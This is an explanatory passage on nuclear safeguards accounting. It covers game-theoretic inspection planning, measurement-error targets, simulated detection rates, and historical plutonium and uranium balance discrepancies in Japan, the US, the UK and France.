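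Inspectors can also add up small differences that would not individually cause an alarm. If they used the counter on 70 cans, the average shortage of 16 grams would be more than three times its uncertainty. The IAEA's sampling plans usually assume that inspectors test each item separately. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* analyses what inspectors gain by also testing D for a whole group of similar items.

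Neither test helps if the store is large enough. In a store with 8 tonnes of plutonium, a state could take 8 kg by removing 0.1% from every can. This is a tenth of the counter's systematic error, so the inspectors could measure every can and still not notice.

### The game between inspector and diverter

A state that knows how inspectors will check its accounts can falsify them in the way inspectors are least likely to detect. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) therefore treats data verification as a problem in game theory. The inspector chooses what to measure, how and when, while the state chooses whether to divert material, how much to take from each place and how to hide it. Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty helped develop this approach.

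Suppose the inspectors have time for only one of two plans. They can give 70 cans a quick radiation check, which can only tell a full can from an empty one, or they can send samples from four cans to a laboratory. The table gives the chance that each plan detects the loss of 8 kg.

| Inspection plan | 20 cans emptied | 20 g taken from each of 400 cans |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation check of 70 cans | 95% | 0% |
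| Laboratory analysis of 4 cans | 15% | Almost 100% |

If the inspectors always used the radiation check, the state would take 20 grams from each of 400 cans and never be caught. If they always used the laboratory, the state would empty 20 cans and escape detection 85% of the time. The inspectors do better by choosing at random, with a 47% chance of using the radiation check and 53% of using the laboratory. Both kinds of diversion then have a 53% chance of detection, so the state gains nothing by preferring one.

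This is the best plan because any change would make one method of diversion easier to hide. If the inspectors used the radiation check 60% of the time, they would catch 63% of states that emptied cans but only 40% of those that took a little from many. A well-informed state would choose the second method, so the inspectors' real detection probability would be 40%. The same reasoning applies when inspectors split their effort between inspection methods during one visit. They should move effort towards whichever diversion is hardest to detect until no diversion method offers the state an advantage.

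The 53% probability may be enough to deter diversion. The state does better to obey the agreement if it would lose more by getting caught than about 0.9 times what it would gain by succeeding. The inspectors benefit from announcing their plan and committing to it, although they must keep secret which check they will use on a given day. If they can change the plan, they have a reason to save effort whenever they expect the state to comply, and the state has a reason to exploit this.

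The game can also involve timing. Suppose the inspectors can make one visit in two months, the state can divert once, and the penalty for getting caught equals the gain from success. If they visit in the first month, the state can safely divert in the second. Their best plan is to visit in the first month with a probability of one-third and otherwise in the second. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends this problem to a state that can divert several times and gains most when it has enough material for a bomb. The inspectors' best plan depends only on how many periods and visits remain. They do not need to know whether an earlier diversion succeeded, which they normally could not find out.

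Real inspections also produce false alarms and missed detections. According to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus solved a game that includes both, with a fixed goal for how soon the inspectors must detect a violation.

Game theory also helps explain why inspectors test MUF − D instead of the MUF and D separately. A state could hide part of the loss by falsification and leave the rest in the MUF. Whatever the split, the expected value of MUF − D rises by the whole amount. The argument in the previous section about the sum of the weekly balances applies again, so if the errors are normally distributed, no other test can guarantee a higher detection probability. If the inspectors sample every entry, the state's best plan is to hide the whole loss by falsification, which makes the operator's MUF look the same whether or not anything is missing.

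### Evidence from outside the balance

An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a container, however much plutonium the plant processes in a year. Seals also help with material in storage, because inspectors can measure a can once, seal it, and rely on that result for as long as the seal stays intact, instead of adding the error of a new measurement. Some seals record every opening electronically. Where material is hard to remeasure, the IAEA normally uses two surveillance or sealing measures, so that it does not lose track of the material if one fails.

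Hakkila and colleagues calculated how well sensors on doors, pipes and other openings would detect the removal of 8 kg from Barnwell's store of 9.9 tonnes of plutonium in solution. If the removal took 10 days, the chance of an alarm was more than 95%, compared with 26% for a weekly balance. The chance fell to 82% if the removal took 30 days and to 19% if it took a year. In the area where the plant received and chopped up spent fuel, the chance stayed above 95% over a year. These results come from models of generic sensors, so a real system might perform worse.

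Inspectors can also check the operator's accounts by monitoring solution tanks. When a plant moves solution between two tanks, the level in one should fall as the level in the other rises. A sudden unexplained drop is suspicious even if nobody knows exactly how much plutonium the tank contains. At the small Karlsruhe reprocessing plant in Germany, which operated from 1971 to 1990, inspectors copied events by hand from the paper charts of 25 tanks. Ehinger and Johnson report that these data helped to resolve discrepancies several times. The charts belonged to the operator, but falsifying many of them consistently would have taken great effort. A slow removal is harder to detect, because a loss of 0.1 litres a day could look like evaporation or sampling.

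Unannounced inspections limit the time a state has to prepare. The model safeguards agreement allows the IAEA to carry out some routine inspections without notice. At some fuel fabrication plants, the operator sends operating data to the IAEA in near real time, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates. By then the operator has already declared its figures and cannot adjust them to suit the visit. Inspectors can also visit two plants at about the same time to stop them from showing the same borrowed material.

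Inspectors also compare the building with the design the state has declared. An undeclared pipe could carry solution around a measurement point, and that solution would not appear in the balance or the tank records. The IAEA can repeat these checks until it has confirmed that the plant is decommissioned. In the early years, operators only had to submit design information six months before a plant opened. The plant was already built by then, so safeguards equipment had to be retrofitted.

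States that accept the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA introduced in 1997, must provide more information and let inspectors look beyond declared nuclear material, including in some non-nuclear buildings next to nuclear sites. Inspectors can wipe surfaces there with cloths, and laboratories can check the cloths for particles of uranium or plutonium, which may reveal undeclared activities.

### Whether this makes up for a weak balance

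Supporters of this wider system argue that to use plutonium from a declared plant, a state has to get it past the sensors, make the accounts and tank records agree, and also process it somewhere inspectors will not find. If the IAEA has good evidence that no hidden plant exists, it can accept a later warning from the accounts. It has therefore relaxed its timeliness goals in some states with an Additional Protocol, under an approach called integrated safeguards.

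The record gives this argument some support. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure where the Additional Protocol was in force. The older system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. But there have been few known attempts to cheat, and a successful diversion would not appear in the record. The failures Baker describes also involve hidden facilities, so they are weak evidence of whether inspectors would notice the loss of 8 kg from a large declared plant.

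In a 2005 paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, Edwin Lyman wrote that the IAEA seemed to be weakening its accounting standards, and that it should not pursue integrated safeguards at the expense of better accounts. The agency's head of safeguards had conceded that the Additional Protocol could not ensure that every undeclared activity would be found. Lyman argued that because hidden plants may escape detection, inspectors must be able to show that no material is leaving the declared ones. He also worried about terrorist groups, which might need only enough plutonium for one or two weapons and would not respond to political pressure after a theft.

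Part of this disagreement is about how to combine evidence of different kinds. Hakkila and colleagues proposed this formula, which assumes that the sources are independent:

overall assurance = 1 − (1 − A × a) × (1 − S × s) × (1 − I)

A is the chance that accounting detects the diversion, and a is the assurance that the accounting data are genuine. S and s are the corresponding values for surveillance, and I covers the inspectors' other activities. For a quick removal from the Barnwell store, A is 26% and S is about 95%. If all the data are genuine and the inspectors do nothing else, the overall chance of detection is 96%. The overall chance falls to 82% if there is a 20% chance that the state has tampered with the surveillance. Hakkila and colleagues could not put reliable values on these factors and knew of no proper way to allow for the links between them.

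For a removal spread over a year, the same study puts the chance of detection at 13% for the annual balance and 19% for surveillance. Together they would detect the loss only about 30% of the time, even if all the data were genuine. The supporters' argument is therefore strong for a sudden removal, or for fuel at the start of the process, but much weaker for a slow removal of purified plutonium. Lengthening the time between checks does not improve the chance of detecting such a slow removal.

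Lyman also questioned how well the system would work during an actual diversion. At Rokkasho, the IAEA has to share a laboratory with the operator, which he said could make tampering easier. Members of the team that designed the plant's safeguards had named "open and full cooperation" between the agency, the state and the operator as the main reason for their success, but a state that was diverting plutonium would have a strong reason to withhold that cooperation.

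## How accurate the measurements are in laboratories, trials and simulated plants

Staff can weigh a container of plutonium oxide to within a few hundredths of a per cent and, in a modern plant, measure the volume of the main input tank to within about a tenth of a per cent. But their radiation measurements of scrap, waste and holdup can be wrong by 10% or more. The evidence is good for the small errors but weaker for the large ones, because most tests use known samples, and simulated plants contain only the errors their designers put in.

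### Expected uncertainties by plant type

In the 1970s the IAEA set an expected uncertainty for closing a material balance at each type of plant. For plutonium, it is 1% at a reprocessing plant and 4% at a separate scrap store. Most estimates for Rokkasho use the 1% figure. A reprocessing plant would have a σMUF of 8 kg, one significant quantity, after processing 800 kg of plutonium. A scrap store would reach the same uncertainty with 200 kg.

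The IAEA acknowledges that it has never revised these values and that they reflect what operators could achieve several decades ago, but it still accepts them as overall limits for a balance. Their age supports the view that 1% is too pessimistic for a new plant, but does not show what the right figure would be. A single percentage for a whole plant also does not show which instruments cause the error, so in the late 1970s safeguards specialists began to draw up separate values for each measurement method.

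### International Target Values

A European working group presented the first list of target values for measurement errors in 1979, covering only chemical analysis. The IAEA's International Target Values followed in 1993 and added weighing, volume measurement and radiation measurement. Each target consists of a random and a systematic error for one measurement of one item under normal working conditions. The targets are not legal requirements, and they are looser than the best results a laboratory could achieve under ideal conditions.

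To set the targets, the IAEA starts from the paired results of operators and inspectors mentioned earlier. Suppose inspectors visit a plant several times and remeasure 20 cans on each visit. The difference between the operator's and inspectors' results varies from can to can within a visit because of random errors. If the average difference varies between visits by more than random errors can explain, the excess comes from systematic errors that changed between visits, for example because someone recalibrated an instrument.

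Analysts must also divide the error between the two parties. A common method uses the covariance between the two sets of results to estimate the real variation between cans, because real differences appear in both sets while each party's own errors appear in only one. Suppose the operator's results have a variance of 25 g², the inspector's 46 g², and the covariance is 21 g². Subtracting the covariance from each variance leaves error variances of 4 g² for the operator and 25 g² for the inspector, or standard deviations of 2 and 5 grams.

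But if both parties analyse portions of the same unrepresentative sample, the sampling error appears in both sets of results and the analysts mistake it for a real difference between cans. They can also underestimate the errors by discarding odd results. The IAEA's glossary warns against discarding extreme values that have no clear explanation.

Experts from laboratories, plants and inspectorates then review the estimates and agree on the final values. Where too few paired measurements exist, they enter a provisional value based on technical judgement. The 2022 edition includes these targets for weighing and for measuring volume:

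| Measurement | Random error (%) | Systematic error (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, electronic balance up to 20 kg | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Weight, platform scale up to 15 t | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Volume, accountancy tank in a new large plant | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Volume, accountancy tank, looser target | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Volume, process tank, concentrated solution | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
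| Volume, process tank, dilute solution | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

Staff use an accountancy tank to measure material for the balance as it enters or leaves the process. The strictest volume target applies to a full tank calibrated with a carefully designed procedure. Even so, if one calibration is used all year, a systematic error of 0.1% on 8 tonnes of plutonium comes to 8 kg. As shown earlier, σMUF must be no more than 2.4 kg for the balance to detect the loss of a significant quantity reliably. The error in input volume alone would exceed that limit, and the chemical analysis, the product and the waste would add further errors.

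The targets describe how well staff measure the items they know about. They do not cover clerical mistakes, broken equipment or material that nobody has measured, so a plant could meet every target and still have several kilograms of plutonium stuck in its pipes.

### Several laboratories and one sample

Laboratories check their instruments by regularly measuring a standard of known composition and plotting the results on a chart, where drift soon becomes visible. This check cannot reveal an error in the standard itself or in a procedure that the laboratory always carries out the same way. In an interlaboratory comparison, an organiser prepares a uniform batch of material, has its composition certified, and sends samples to many laboratories. Each laboratory analyses its sample without knowing the certified value, then reports a result and an uncertainty.

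The organiser first divides each laboratory's deviation from the certified value by the combined uncertainty of the reported and certified values. If a solution contains 10.00 mg of plutonium per gram and a laboratory reports 9.95 mg with a standard uncertainty of 0.02 mg, its result is 2.5 standard deviations too low (ignoring the small uncertainty of the certified value). One such result could be chance, but if many laboratories are this far off, they are underestimating their errors.

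The organiser also compares the spread between laboratories with the uncertainties they claim. If ten laboratories each claim an uncertainty of 0.2% but their results have a standard deviation of 0.4%, the unexplained part is √(0.4² − 0.2²), or about 0.35%. Each laboratory probably repeats its own share of this error in every analysis, which makes it a systematic error. On an input of 8 tonnes, it would contribute 28 kg of uncertainty that the laboratory's own error budget would not include.

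Safeguards authorities use such comparisons to judge operators' laboratories. The laboratory at Rokkasho analyses thousands of samples from different parts of the process. *Technical Review of Operator's Destructive Analyses at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (Sato, Toervenyi and colleagues, 2014) describes how experts from the operator, the Japanese authorities and the IAEA have jointly reviewed the laboratory's methods since 2012. The experts watched demonstrations, examined the laboratory's own quality checks and its results in interlaboratory comparisons, and recommended improvements. They did this partly to confirm that the analyses met the latest target values.

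Comparisons test how well a laboratory analyses a clean, well-mixed sample, but not how the plant takes its samples. At the Karlsruhe reprocessing plant, according to Ehinger and Johnson, the IAEA found that the operator was filtering samples before analysis. The filter removed particles of undissolved fuel, so the laboratory could not measure the plutonium in them, however accurate its analysis. Those particles went on through the process and into the waste, and contributed to the MUF.

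### Scrap, waste and holdup

Chemists can usually measure the plutonium in a clean solution to within a few tenths of a per cent by destructive analysis, in which they take a small sample, dissolve or dilute it if necessary, and use it up in testing. The method works only if the sample represents the whole batch, which staff cannot ensure for a drum of mixed waste or powder lodged in a ventilation duct.

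Errors of 10% and more are common when plutonium is measured from outside its container by the radiation it emits. The number of neutrons or gamma rays that reach a detector depends on how much plutonium there is, where it is, what surrounds it and which isotopes it contains. A lump in the middle of a drum absorbs some of its own gamma rays, so it gives a lower reading than the same amount spread thinly near the wall. Damp material slows neutrons and changes the count. Counting for longer reduces the random error, but it does not correct a wrong assumption about any of these conditions.

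An assumption of this kind can bias the measurement of leached hulls, the pieces of metal tube that remain after acid has dissolved the fuel inside them. The inspectors' counter at Rokkasho detects neutrons from curium-244, another element in spent fuel, because its stronger signal masks that of plutonium. Staff then multiply the amount of curium by the ratio of plutonium to curium in the dissolved fuel, assuming that the ratio in the hulls is the same. If the ratio in the hulls is 10% lower, every result will be about 11% too high. Ehinger and Johnson describe the measurement as only "semi-quantitative" and report that experts still disagree about whether the two ratios are the same.

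Workers handle plutonium powder in gloveboxes, which are sealed enclosures with gloves fitted in the walls. Rokkasho has 142 neutron detectors on the gloveboxes in the part of the plant that turns solution into mixed uranium and plutonium oxide. A computer combines their signals to estimate how much plutonium each box contains. This plutonium inventory measurement system has a reported uncertainty of 6%, so if the boxes held 50 kg, the error would be 3 kg. Two inventories with independent errors of this size would give a σMUF of 4.2 kg even if every transfer were measured perfectly, and the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect would be 14 kg. If the same calibration error affected both inventories, most of it would cancel.

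The operator calibrated the system during commissioning by putting known amounts of plutonium into the boxes. This was a better test than a calculation because it used the real equipment, but the equipment was new and everyone knew how much powder was there. After years of operation, powder may have settled in corners and filters, where it gives a different signal per gram. A similar problem in the gloveboxes of another Japanese plant led to a long dispute, described in the next section.

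### Trials in real equipment

Before the operator built the input accountancy tank at Rokkasho, Japanese engineers made an exact copy at a demonstration facility to study how well it could be measured. Ehinger and Johnson report that the real tank still had a serious fault. Staff determine the liquid level by bubbling air through submerged tubes and measuring the pressure. Metal sheaths held these tubes steady, but during trials without radioactive material the inspectors found that air collected beneath the sheaths and made the readings wrong. The operator had to cut the sheaths away at great cost.

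Nobody listing the tank's known uncertainties in advance would have included this error. After the repairs and calibration, the IAEA's instruments measured volume in the plant's 12 most important vessels with an uncertainty of ±0.05%. If that is one standard deviation and the whole error is systematic, it comes to 4 kg on an input of 8 tonnes. This is half the strictest target value, but it still exceeds the 2.4 kg allowed for the whole balance. Conditions during commissioning were also favourable, because staff could set up calibration equipment for some vessels inside cells that are now closed because of radiation. Later recalibrations of those vessels have to use different pipes.

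Equipment in which liquid keeps flowing is harder to test than a tank. The operator built scale models of Rokkasho's extraction columns and plutonium evaporator to develop formulas for the amount of plutonium inside the real equipment. Tests on a model can show whether a formula works for known flows and concentrations. The formula's accuracy in the full-size equipment depends on how closely the model matches that equipment, including its deposits and irregular operation.

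American laboratories installed and tested new safeguards instruments, including parts of a near-real-time accounting system, at the full-size Barnwell plant. The plant was finished in the late 1970s and could have processed 5 tonnes of spent fuel a day. However, the US government suspended commercial reprocessing in 1977, and Barnwell closed in 1983 without having reprocessed any commercial fuel. The trials could therefore show that the instruments worked in a large plant and delivered data quickly, but not how large the MUF would be after a year of handling dissolved spent fuel, with worn equipment and accumulated waste.

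### Calculated and simulated detection rates

Hakkila and colleagues calculated the detection probabilities quoted earlier for Barnwell using the plant's design and assumed measurement errors, not results from these trials. They also calculated probabilities for the area where the plant would have chopped up and dissolved the fuel. The results below are for a loss of 8 kg and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each balance.

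| Balance period | Chopping and dissolving | Chemical separation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 64% | 97% |
| 30 days | 25% | 82% |
| 180 days | 11% | 25% |
| 360 days | 9% | 20% |

These figures hold only if the assumed errors are right, which the calculation cannot confirm.

Cavaluzzi and Gibbs (2013), in *Safeguards Inventory and Process Monitoring Regulatory Comparison*, calculated σMUF for models of a reprocessing plant and two kinds of fuel fabrication plant over a range of throughputs. The reprocessing plant ranged from 25 to 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year. They found that the accounting rules in the United States, Russia and China could generally ensure detection of one significant quantity only at throughputs well below those of normal operation. They recommended detection limits in kilograms instead of percentages. The calculation gives only σMUF, so it cannot show what a plant's actual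 MUF values would be.

A simulation can produce a whole series of such values. *Low Enriched Fuel Fabrication Safeguards Modeling* (Higgins and Cipiti, 2022) simulated a plant that makes 300 tonnes of uranium dioxide fuel a year, enriched to 3% uranium-235, which is about a sixth of what the largest American fuel plants can process. The program follows the uranium from gas cylinders through powder and pellets to finished rods, including scrap that goes back into the process. It creates the measured values by applying the error model described earlier to the true amounts. The errors, based on the IAEA's target values, were mostly 3 to 5% random and 2% systematic.

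Higgins and Cipiti ran the model 100 times to find the average MUF and σMUF. They then simulated two slow losses from the main processing area, one faster than the other, and applied Page's test to balances closed about every two months. They report "very high probabilities of detection" for both losses, but do not give percentages or the amount of uranium missing.

The size of the loss matters because the simulated measurements are poor. About 1.9 tonnes of uranium-235 pass through the main area in one balance period. A systematic error of 2% on the finished rods alone would be about 38 kg, so the smallest loss that one balance could reliably detect is at least 124 kg of uranium-235, well above the significant quantity of 75 kg. The simulated σMUF would also be several times the 0.125% of active inventory that US regulators allow at such plants. Even if a loss large enough to stand out against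 these errors is easy to detect in the simulation, that might be little evidence about how well the loss of one significant quantity could be detected.

The simulation used an alarm threshold of 0.6, which 5% of the standardised MUF values exceeded when nothing was missing. If these values had a standard deviation of one, as the method requires, 5% of them would exceed 1.64. The simulated balances therefore seem to have varied much less than the calculated σMUF implied. With a threshold based on such data, the test would detect smaller losses than it could in a plant whose errors were as large as σMUF implied.

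Higgins and Cipiti call holdup a current concern that can take plant staff many hours to resolve. To include it in a simulation, analysts must assume how much material sticks to each piece of equipment and how quickly it builds up. They can then use the model to compare measurement plans or see which instrument contributes most to σMUF, but not to find out how much uranium is stuck in a real plant.

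### New reprocessing and reactor designs

The problem is greater for types of plant that nobody has yet operated commercially. In pyroprocessing, staff place chopped fuel in molten salt and use an electric current to separate the uranium and plutonium from the waste. The fuel enters as a solid, so there is no input tank from which to take a well-mixed sample. Some plutonium also stays in the salt and builds up from month to month.

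One proposal is to measure the solid fuel with gamma rays tuned to an energy that plutonium-239 nuclei absorb. The beam passes through a fuel pin, then strikes a foil made of the same isotope. The more plutonium-239 the pin contains, the fewer gamma rays of that energy reach the foil, and the fewer the foil re-emits. The aim is to measure with an error of 1% in five minutes. Barker, Hargreaves and colleagues report in *Safeguards modeling for studies of pyroprocessing input accountancy and fuel impacts* that this would take about a trillion photons a second for plutonium, and that no existing source is strong enough. They therefore simulated the instrument and used the resulting errors in a simulation of the whole plant.

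A plant that processes 25 tonnes of fuel a year and closes its balance every 30 days would have a calculated σMUF of about 2.1 kg of plutonium. This is below the 2.4 kg limit, so the balance could detect the loss of 8 kg within one period. It is less sensitive to a slow loss. If the errors in the twelve periods were independent, σMUF for the year would be 7.3 kg and the detectable loss 24 kg. If the same error recurred every period, σMUF would be 25 kg and the detectable loss 83 kg.

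The uranium results were less reassuring because the simulated plant showed an apparent gain of 2 to 3 kg of uranium-235 every month, or about 33 kg over the year. Barker and colleagues attribute the gains to how the model does its accounting and consider them acceptable for comparing different plant designs. At a real plant, an inspector who saw twelve gains in a row would have to consider a calibration error, a mistake in the records or an attempt to hide a removal.

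Liquid-fuel reactors would also be bulk-handling facilities, because their uranium or plutonium circulates in molten salt and there are no fuel assemblies to count. As at other reactors, staff would have to calculate how much nuclear material the reactor consumed and produced. If the salt contained 1,000 kg of plutonium and staff could determine the amount to within 1%, each inventory would have an error of 10 kg, more than a significant quantity, even if nothing entered or left the reactor.

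Machine-learning programs might detect patterns in plant data that the standard tests miss. A designer without years of records from a new type of plant would have to train the program on simulated data, so what it learned as normal would depend on the simulation's assumptions about measurement errors and holdup. A high detection rate on more data from the same simulation would show that the program had learned those patterns well. If material accumulated in a real plant somewhere the simulation left out, the program might falsely report a theft, or operators might raise the alarm threshold so far that the program would miss a real theft.

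## What plant records and investigated discrepancies show

Published records are consistent with the theory that the recorded and measured amounts of material at a bulk-handling plant do not match exactly, and that the difference tends to be largest where the most material passes through. Over decades, however, the differences do not average out as independent measurement errors would. Most are apparent losses, usually because waste was badly measured or plutonium stuck to the equipment, and operators have sometimes taken years to explain them. None of the investigations described here found a theft, but several produced a new estimate of where the material had gone without recovering it.

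### Japan's account for 2025

Japan publishes a yearly account of its separated plutonium, which is plutonium that a plant has extracted from spent fuel and no reactor has yet used. The edition of August 2026, *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026) from Japan's Cabinet Office, gives these figures for 2025:

| Entry | Reprocessing plants (kg) | Fuel fabrication plant (kg) |
|---|---|---|
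| Stock on 1 January | 3,784 | 3,908 |
| Receipts and shipments | 0 | 0 |
| Transfer to retained waste | −1.0 | – |
| Return from retained waste | +0.9 | – |
| Radioactive decay | −0.5 | −1.8 |
| MUF | −3.2 | +0.5 |
| Stock on 31 December | 3,781 | 3,907 |

The Cabinet Office writes every decrease as a negative number, which reverses the usual sign of the MUF. Under the usual convention, the reprocessing plants had a MUF of +3.2 kg, an apparent loss, and the fuel plant had a MUF of −0.5 kg, an apparent gain.

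The apparent loss is 0.08% of the stock and less than half a significant quantity. It is still interesting because the plants neither received nor recovered any separated plutonium that year. Tokai is being dismantled, and Rokkasho is not yet finished. The large errors in measuring a year's input and output therefore cannot explain the difference, which must have arisen in the stock itself or in the small movements for sampling and inspection.

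The Cabinet Office says only that a MUF may come from measurement error or from plutonium sticking to equipment. If staff had remeasured the whole stock with a new calibration, a shift of less than 0.1% would be enough to produce the 3.2 kg. If most of the plutonium stayed in sealed containers at its old recorded values, those values would cancel out, and the 3.2 kg would have come from a much smaller amount of material. The table also adds two operators' plants together, so a loss of 5 kg at one and a gain of 1.8 kg at the other would give the same total.

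Outsiders cannot test the figure either, because the account does not give σMUF. With the usual 5% false alarm probability, 3.2 kg would cause an alarm if σMUF were below about 1.9 kg. The IAEA and the Japanese authorities have the data to check this. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority found that licensees had properly accounted for all nuclear material in 2025, a finding that does not require the MUF to be zero. In June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all of the material had remained in peaceful activities.

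The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese anti-nuclear group, warned in *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)* that MUF can add up to more than a significant quantity over several years, even if each year's value is below it. Three losses of 3.2 kg, for example, would total 9.6 kg. Random errors tend to cancel over the years, but a lasting bias or growing holdup does not. According to the group, the government replied that seals and surveillance supplement the balances. That reply is fairly convincing for plutonium in sealed storage, but less so for an operating plant, where much of the material is in pipes and tanks.

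Japan also separately records plutonium that it considers unrecoverable for the time being, such as traces in radioactive waste. The total was 141 kg at the end of 2025. Plutonium that an operator moves to retained waste leaves the book inventory, so an error in the amount transferred affects the MUF for the period of the transfer but not later ones.

### The American plutonium balance

The largest published differences come from the American weapons programme. In *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012), the US Department of Energy reported that the government had made or acquired 111.7 tonnes of plutonium and recorded the removal of 14.0 tonnes, mainly as waste and in nuclear tests. After an adjustment of 0.1 tonnes for rounding and classified transactions, 97.8 tonnes should have remained. The actual inventory was 95.4 tonnes, so the cumulative inventory difference was 2.4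 tonnes, or 300 significant quantities.

Most of this difference comes from two sites: 1.1 tonnes from Hanford, which produced plutonium in Washington State, and 0.9 tonnes from Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado. The national difference was 2.8 tonnes in 1994 and fell because workers recovered about 0.3 tonnes while closing Rocky Flats and 0.1 tonnes at Hanford. That plutonium had been on the sites all along, although the books showed it as an apparent loss.

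The department attributes much of the rest to waste that contained more plutonium than the records showed. Between 1954 and 1970, Rocky Flats sent waste to Idaho for burial and recorded 333 kg of plutonium in it. In the 1950s and 1960s, staff could not measure the contents of the containers well. A joint study by the two sites in 1995 raised the estimate to 1,101 kg. The study raised the figure for 1966 from 32 to 153 kg but lowered the one for 1968 from 68 to 26 kg.

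Entering this 769 kg correction in the accounts would remove most of the Rocky Flats difference. But the correction is an estimate, and an error of just over 1% in it would amount to a significant quantity (8 kg). The department warns that its waste figures have a wide margin of uncertainty and that some have more digits than the measurements justify. The study therefore offers a plausible explanation for a very large discrepancy, but it cannot rule out that someone took 8 kg.

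Adding waste to the national balance does not necessarily bring it closer to zero. The department estimates that 9.7 tonnes of plutonium are in waste, but the balance records only 7.8 tonnes as discarded. The other 1.9 tonnes, a little of which came from commercial users, would explain most of the 2.4 tonnes unaccounted for. However, *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex*, by the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington research group, gives an independent preliminary estimate of 12.7 tonnes discarded. With that figure and the other entries unchanged, the balance would show an apparent gain of 2.5 tonnes. If the estimate is right, either the reactors made more plutonium than the records show or another entry is wrong.

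Production is uncertain too, because staff calculated how much plutonium the reactors had made. *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the department's 1996 history of its plutonium, attributes 68% of the inventory difference to the years before the late 1960s, when both these calculations and the measurements were less accurate. It lists seven causes of inventory differences:

- uncertain measurements of holdup
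- wide variation in the form of the material
- statistical variation in measurements
- a lack of instruments for some materials
- uncertain measurements of waste
- unmeasured material from spills
- recording, reporting and rounding errors

The chapter also notes that the sites with the highest throughput had the largest differences, which it treats as a sign that measurement and operations, not security failures, were mainly responsible. The pattern supports that explanation because the error model predicts it, but a busy site also has more material to steal and a larger σMUF to hide a theft in. The department's better argument is that it investigated each difference and compared it with security records, although the strength of that argument depends on how complete those records were in the 1940s and 1950s.

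### Losses and gains of highly enriched uranium

The department also published a balance for highly enriched uranium up to September 1996. Its report, *Highly Enriched Uranium*, gives a cumulative inventory difference of 3.2 tonnes of uranium-235, or 128 significant quantities, split about equally between government and commercial sites. According to the History News Network, which quotes the report, the United States produced 859.2 tonnes of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, so the difference is about 0.4% of production.

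The government total combines large losses with a large gain:

| Site | Cumulative inventory difference (kg uranium-235) |
|---|---|
| Y-12 Plant | +1,017 |
| Portsmouth enrichment plant | +353 |
| Rocky Flats | +308 |
| Savannah River | −422 |
| All other government sites together | +355 |
| Total | +1,611 |

Without the apparent gain at Savannah River, the total would be more than 2,000 kg. A national total can therefore look better than the accounts of the individual sites.

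The pattern is more regular at the commercial plants, where all 19 that the report lists by name show an apparent loss. The largest cumulative losses are 345 kg at the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation in Apollo, Pennsylvania, 325 kg at Nuclear Fuel Services and 163 kg at Babcock and Wilcox. If each plant had been as likely to show a gain as a loss, the chance of all 19 showing a loss would be about one in 500,000. The report combines the smaller plants, which may hide a few gains, but pure chance is still a poor explanation.

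According to the department, unmeasured waste and unrecorded holdup push the MUF towards an apparent loss year after year. This explanation fits the pattern at the commercial plants, but repeated small thefts would produce the same pattern, so the department had to look at other evidence.

The department had reported a cumulative gain of 43 kg at K-25, an enrichment plant in Tennessee, but *Highly Enriched Uranium* corrected this to a loss of 113 kg. Someone had used the figure for 1987 alone as the total for the plant's entire history. The mistake of 156 kg, more than six significant quantities, would not appear in any calculation of σMUF because it was not a measurement error.

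The 3.2-tonne figure also excludes differences inside the large gaseous diffusion plants, which enriched uranium by pumping it as a gas through long chains of equipment. Only a small part of that gas was highly enriched at any time, and nobody could separate its share of the difference from the rest. The department reports those differences elsewhere.

### Investigated discrepancies

National totals combine discrepancies with many different causes, which are easier to see in individual cases. Four of the best-known cases at plutonium plants had different causes, and different events led to their discovery.

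| Plant | Amount | Main explanation | What drew attention to it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium Fuel Production Facility, Japan | About 69 kg by 1994 | Holdup in gloveboxes | Operators noticed the problem soon after start-up in 1988 | Operator reported less than 10 kg in November 1996 |
| Tokai reprocessing plant, Japan | 206 kg, later 59 kg | Waste, fuel cladding and decay | Comparison with the plutonium expected in the fuel | Built up from 1977; revised in 2003 |
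| THORP, United Kingdom | About 190 kg | Leaking pipe | Anomalous shipper-receiver difference | About nine months |
| Cadarache, France | 22 kg recovered by October 2009, against 8 kg expected | Holdup in gloveboxes | Clean-out for decommissioning | Five years after the plant closed |

Many of these figures come from Lyman's 2005 paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center and from Kuperman and colleagues, who criticise safeguards. Lyman is an author of both, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. For the two Japanese cases, press reports also record what the operator, the government or the IAEA said at the time.

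### Plutonium stuck in the gloveboxes

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility made mixed uranium and plutonium oxide fuel at Tokai-mura, north of Tokyo. Powder stuck to the inside of its gloveboxes, and by 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg. The operator, the Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC), had worked with Los Alamos on a system that measured radiation from outside the boxes to estimate how much plutonium was in them, with an overall uncertainty of about 15%.

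An uncertainty of 15% on 69 kg is about 10 kg. If the 15% is one standard deviation, as much as 17 kg could be missing within the usual 95% limit, even if the system's best estimate matched the MUF exactly. If it is two standard deviations, the limit is 8.5 kg, slightly more than the significant quantity of 8 kg. Either way, the inspectors could not use these measurements alone to rule out that 8 kg was missing. The IAEA therefore wanted PNC to cut the boxes open, take out the plutonium and analyse it chemically.

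PNC resisted, and the dispute stayed private until the Nuclear Control Institute disclosed it in May 1994. The government replied that nothing was missing, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman said "It is there", according to *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy* in the Christian Science Monitor. The newspaper also reported that the margin of error might conceal enough plutonium for a weapon, but that even Jinzaburo Takagi, a prominent Japanese critic of nuclear power, doubted that any had left the plant.

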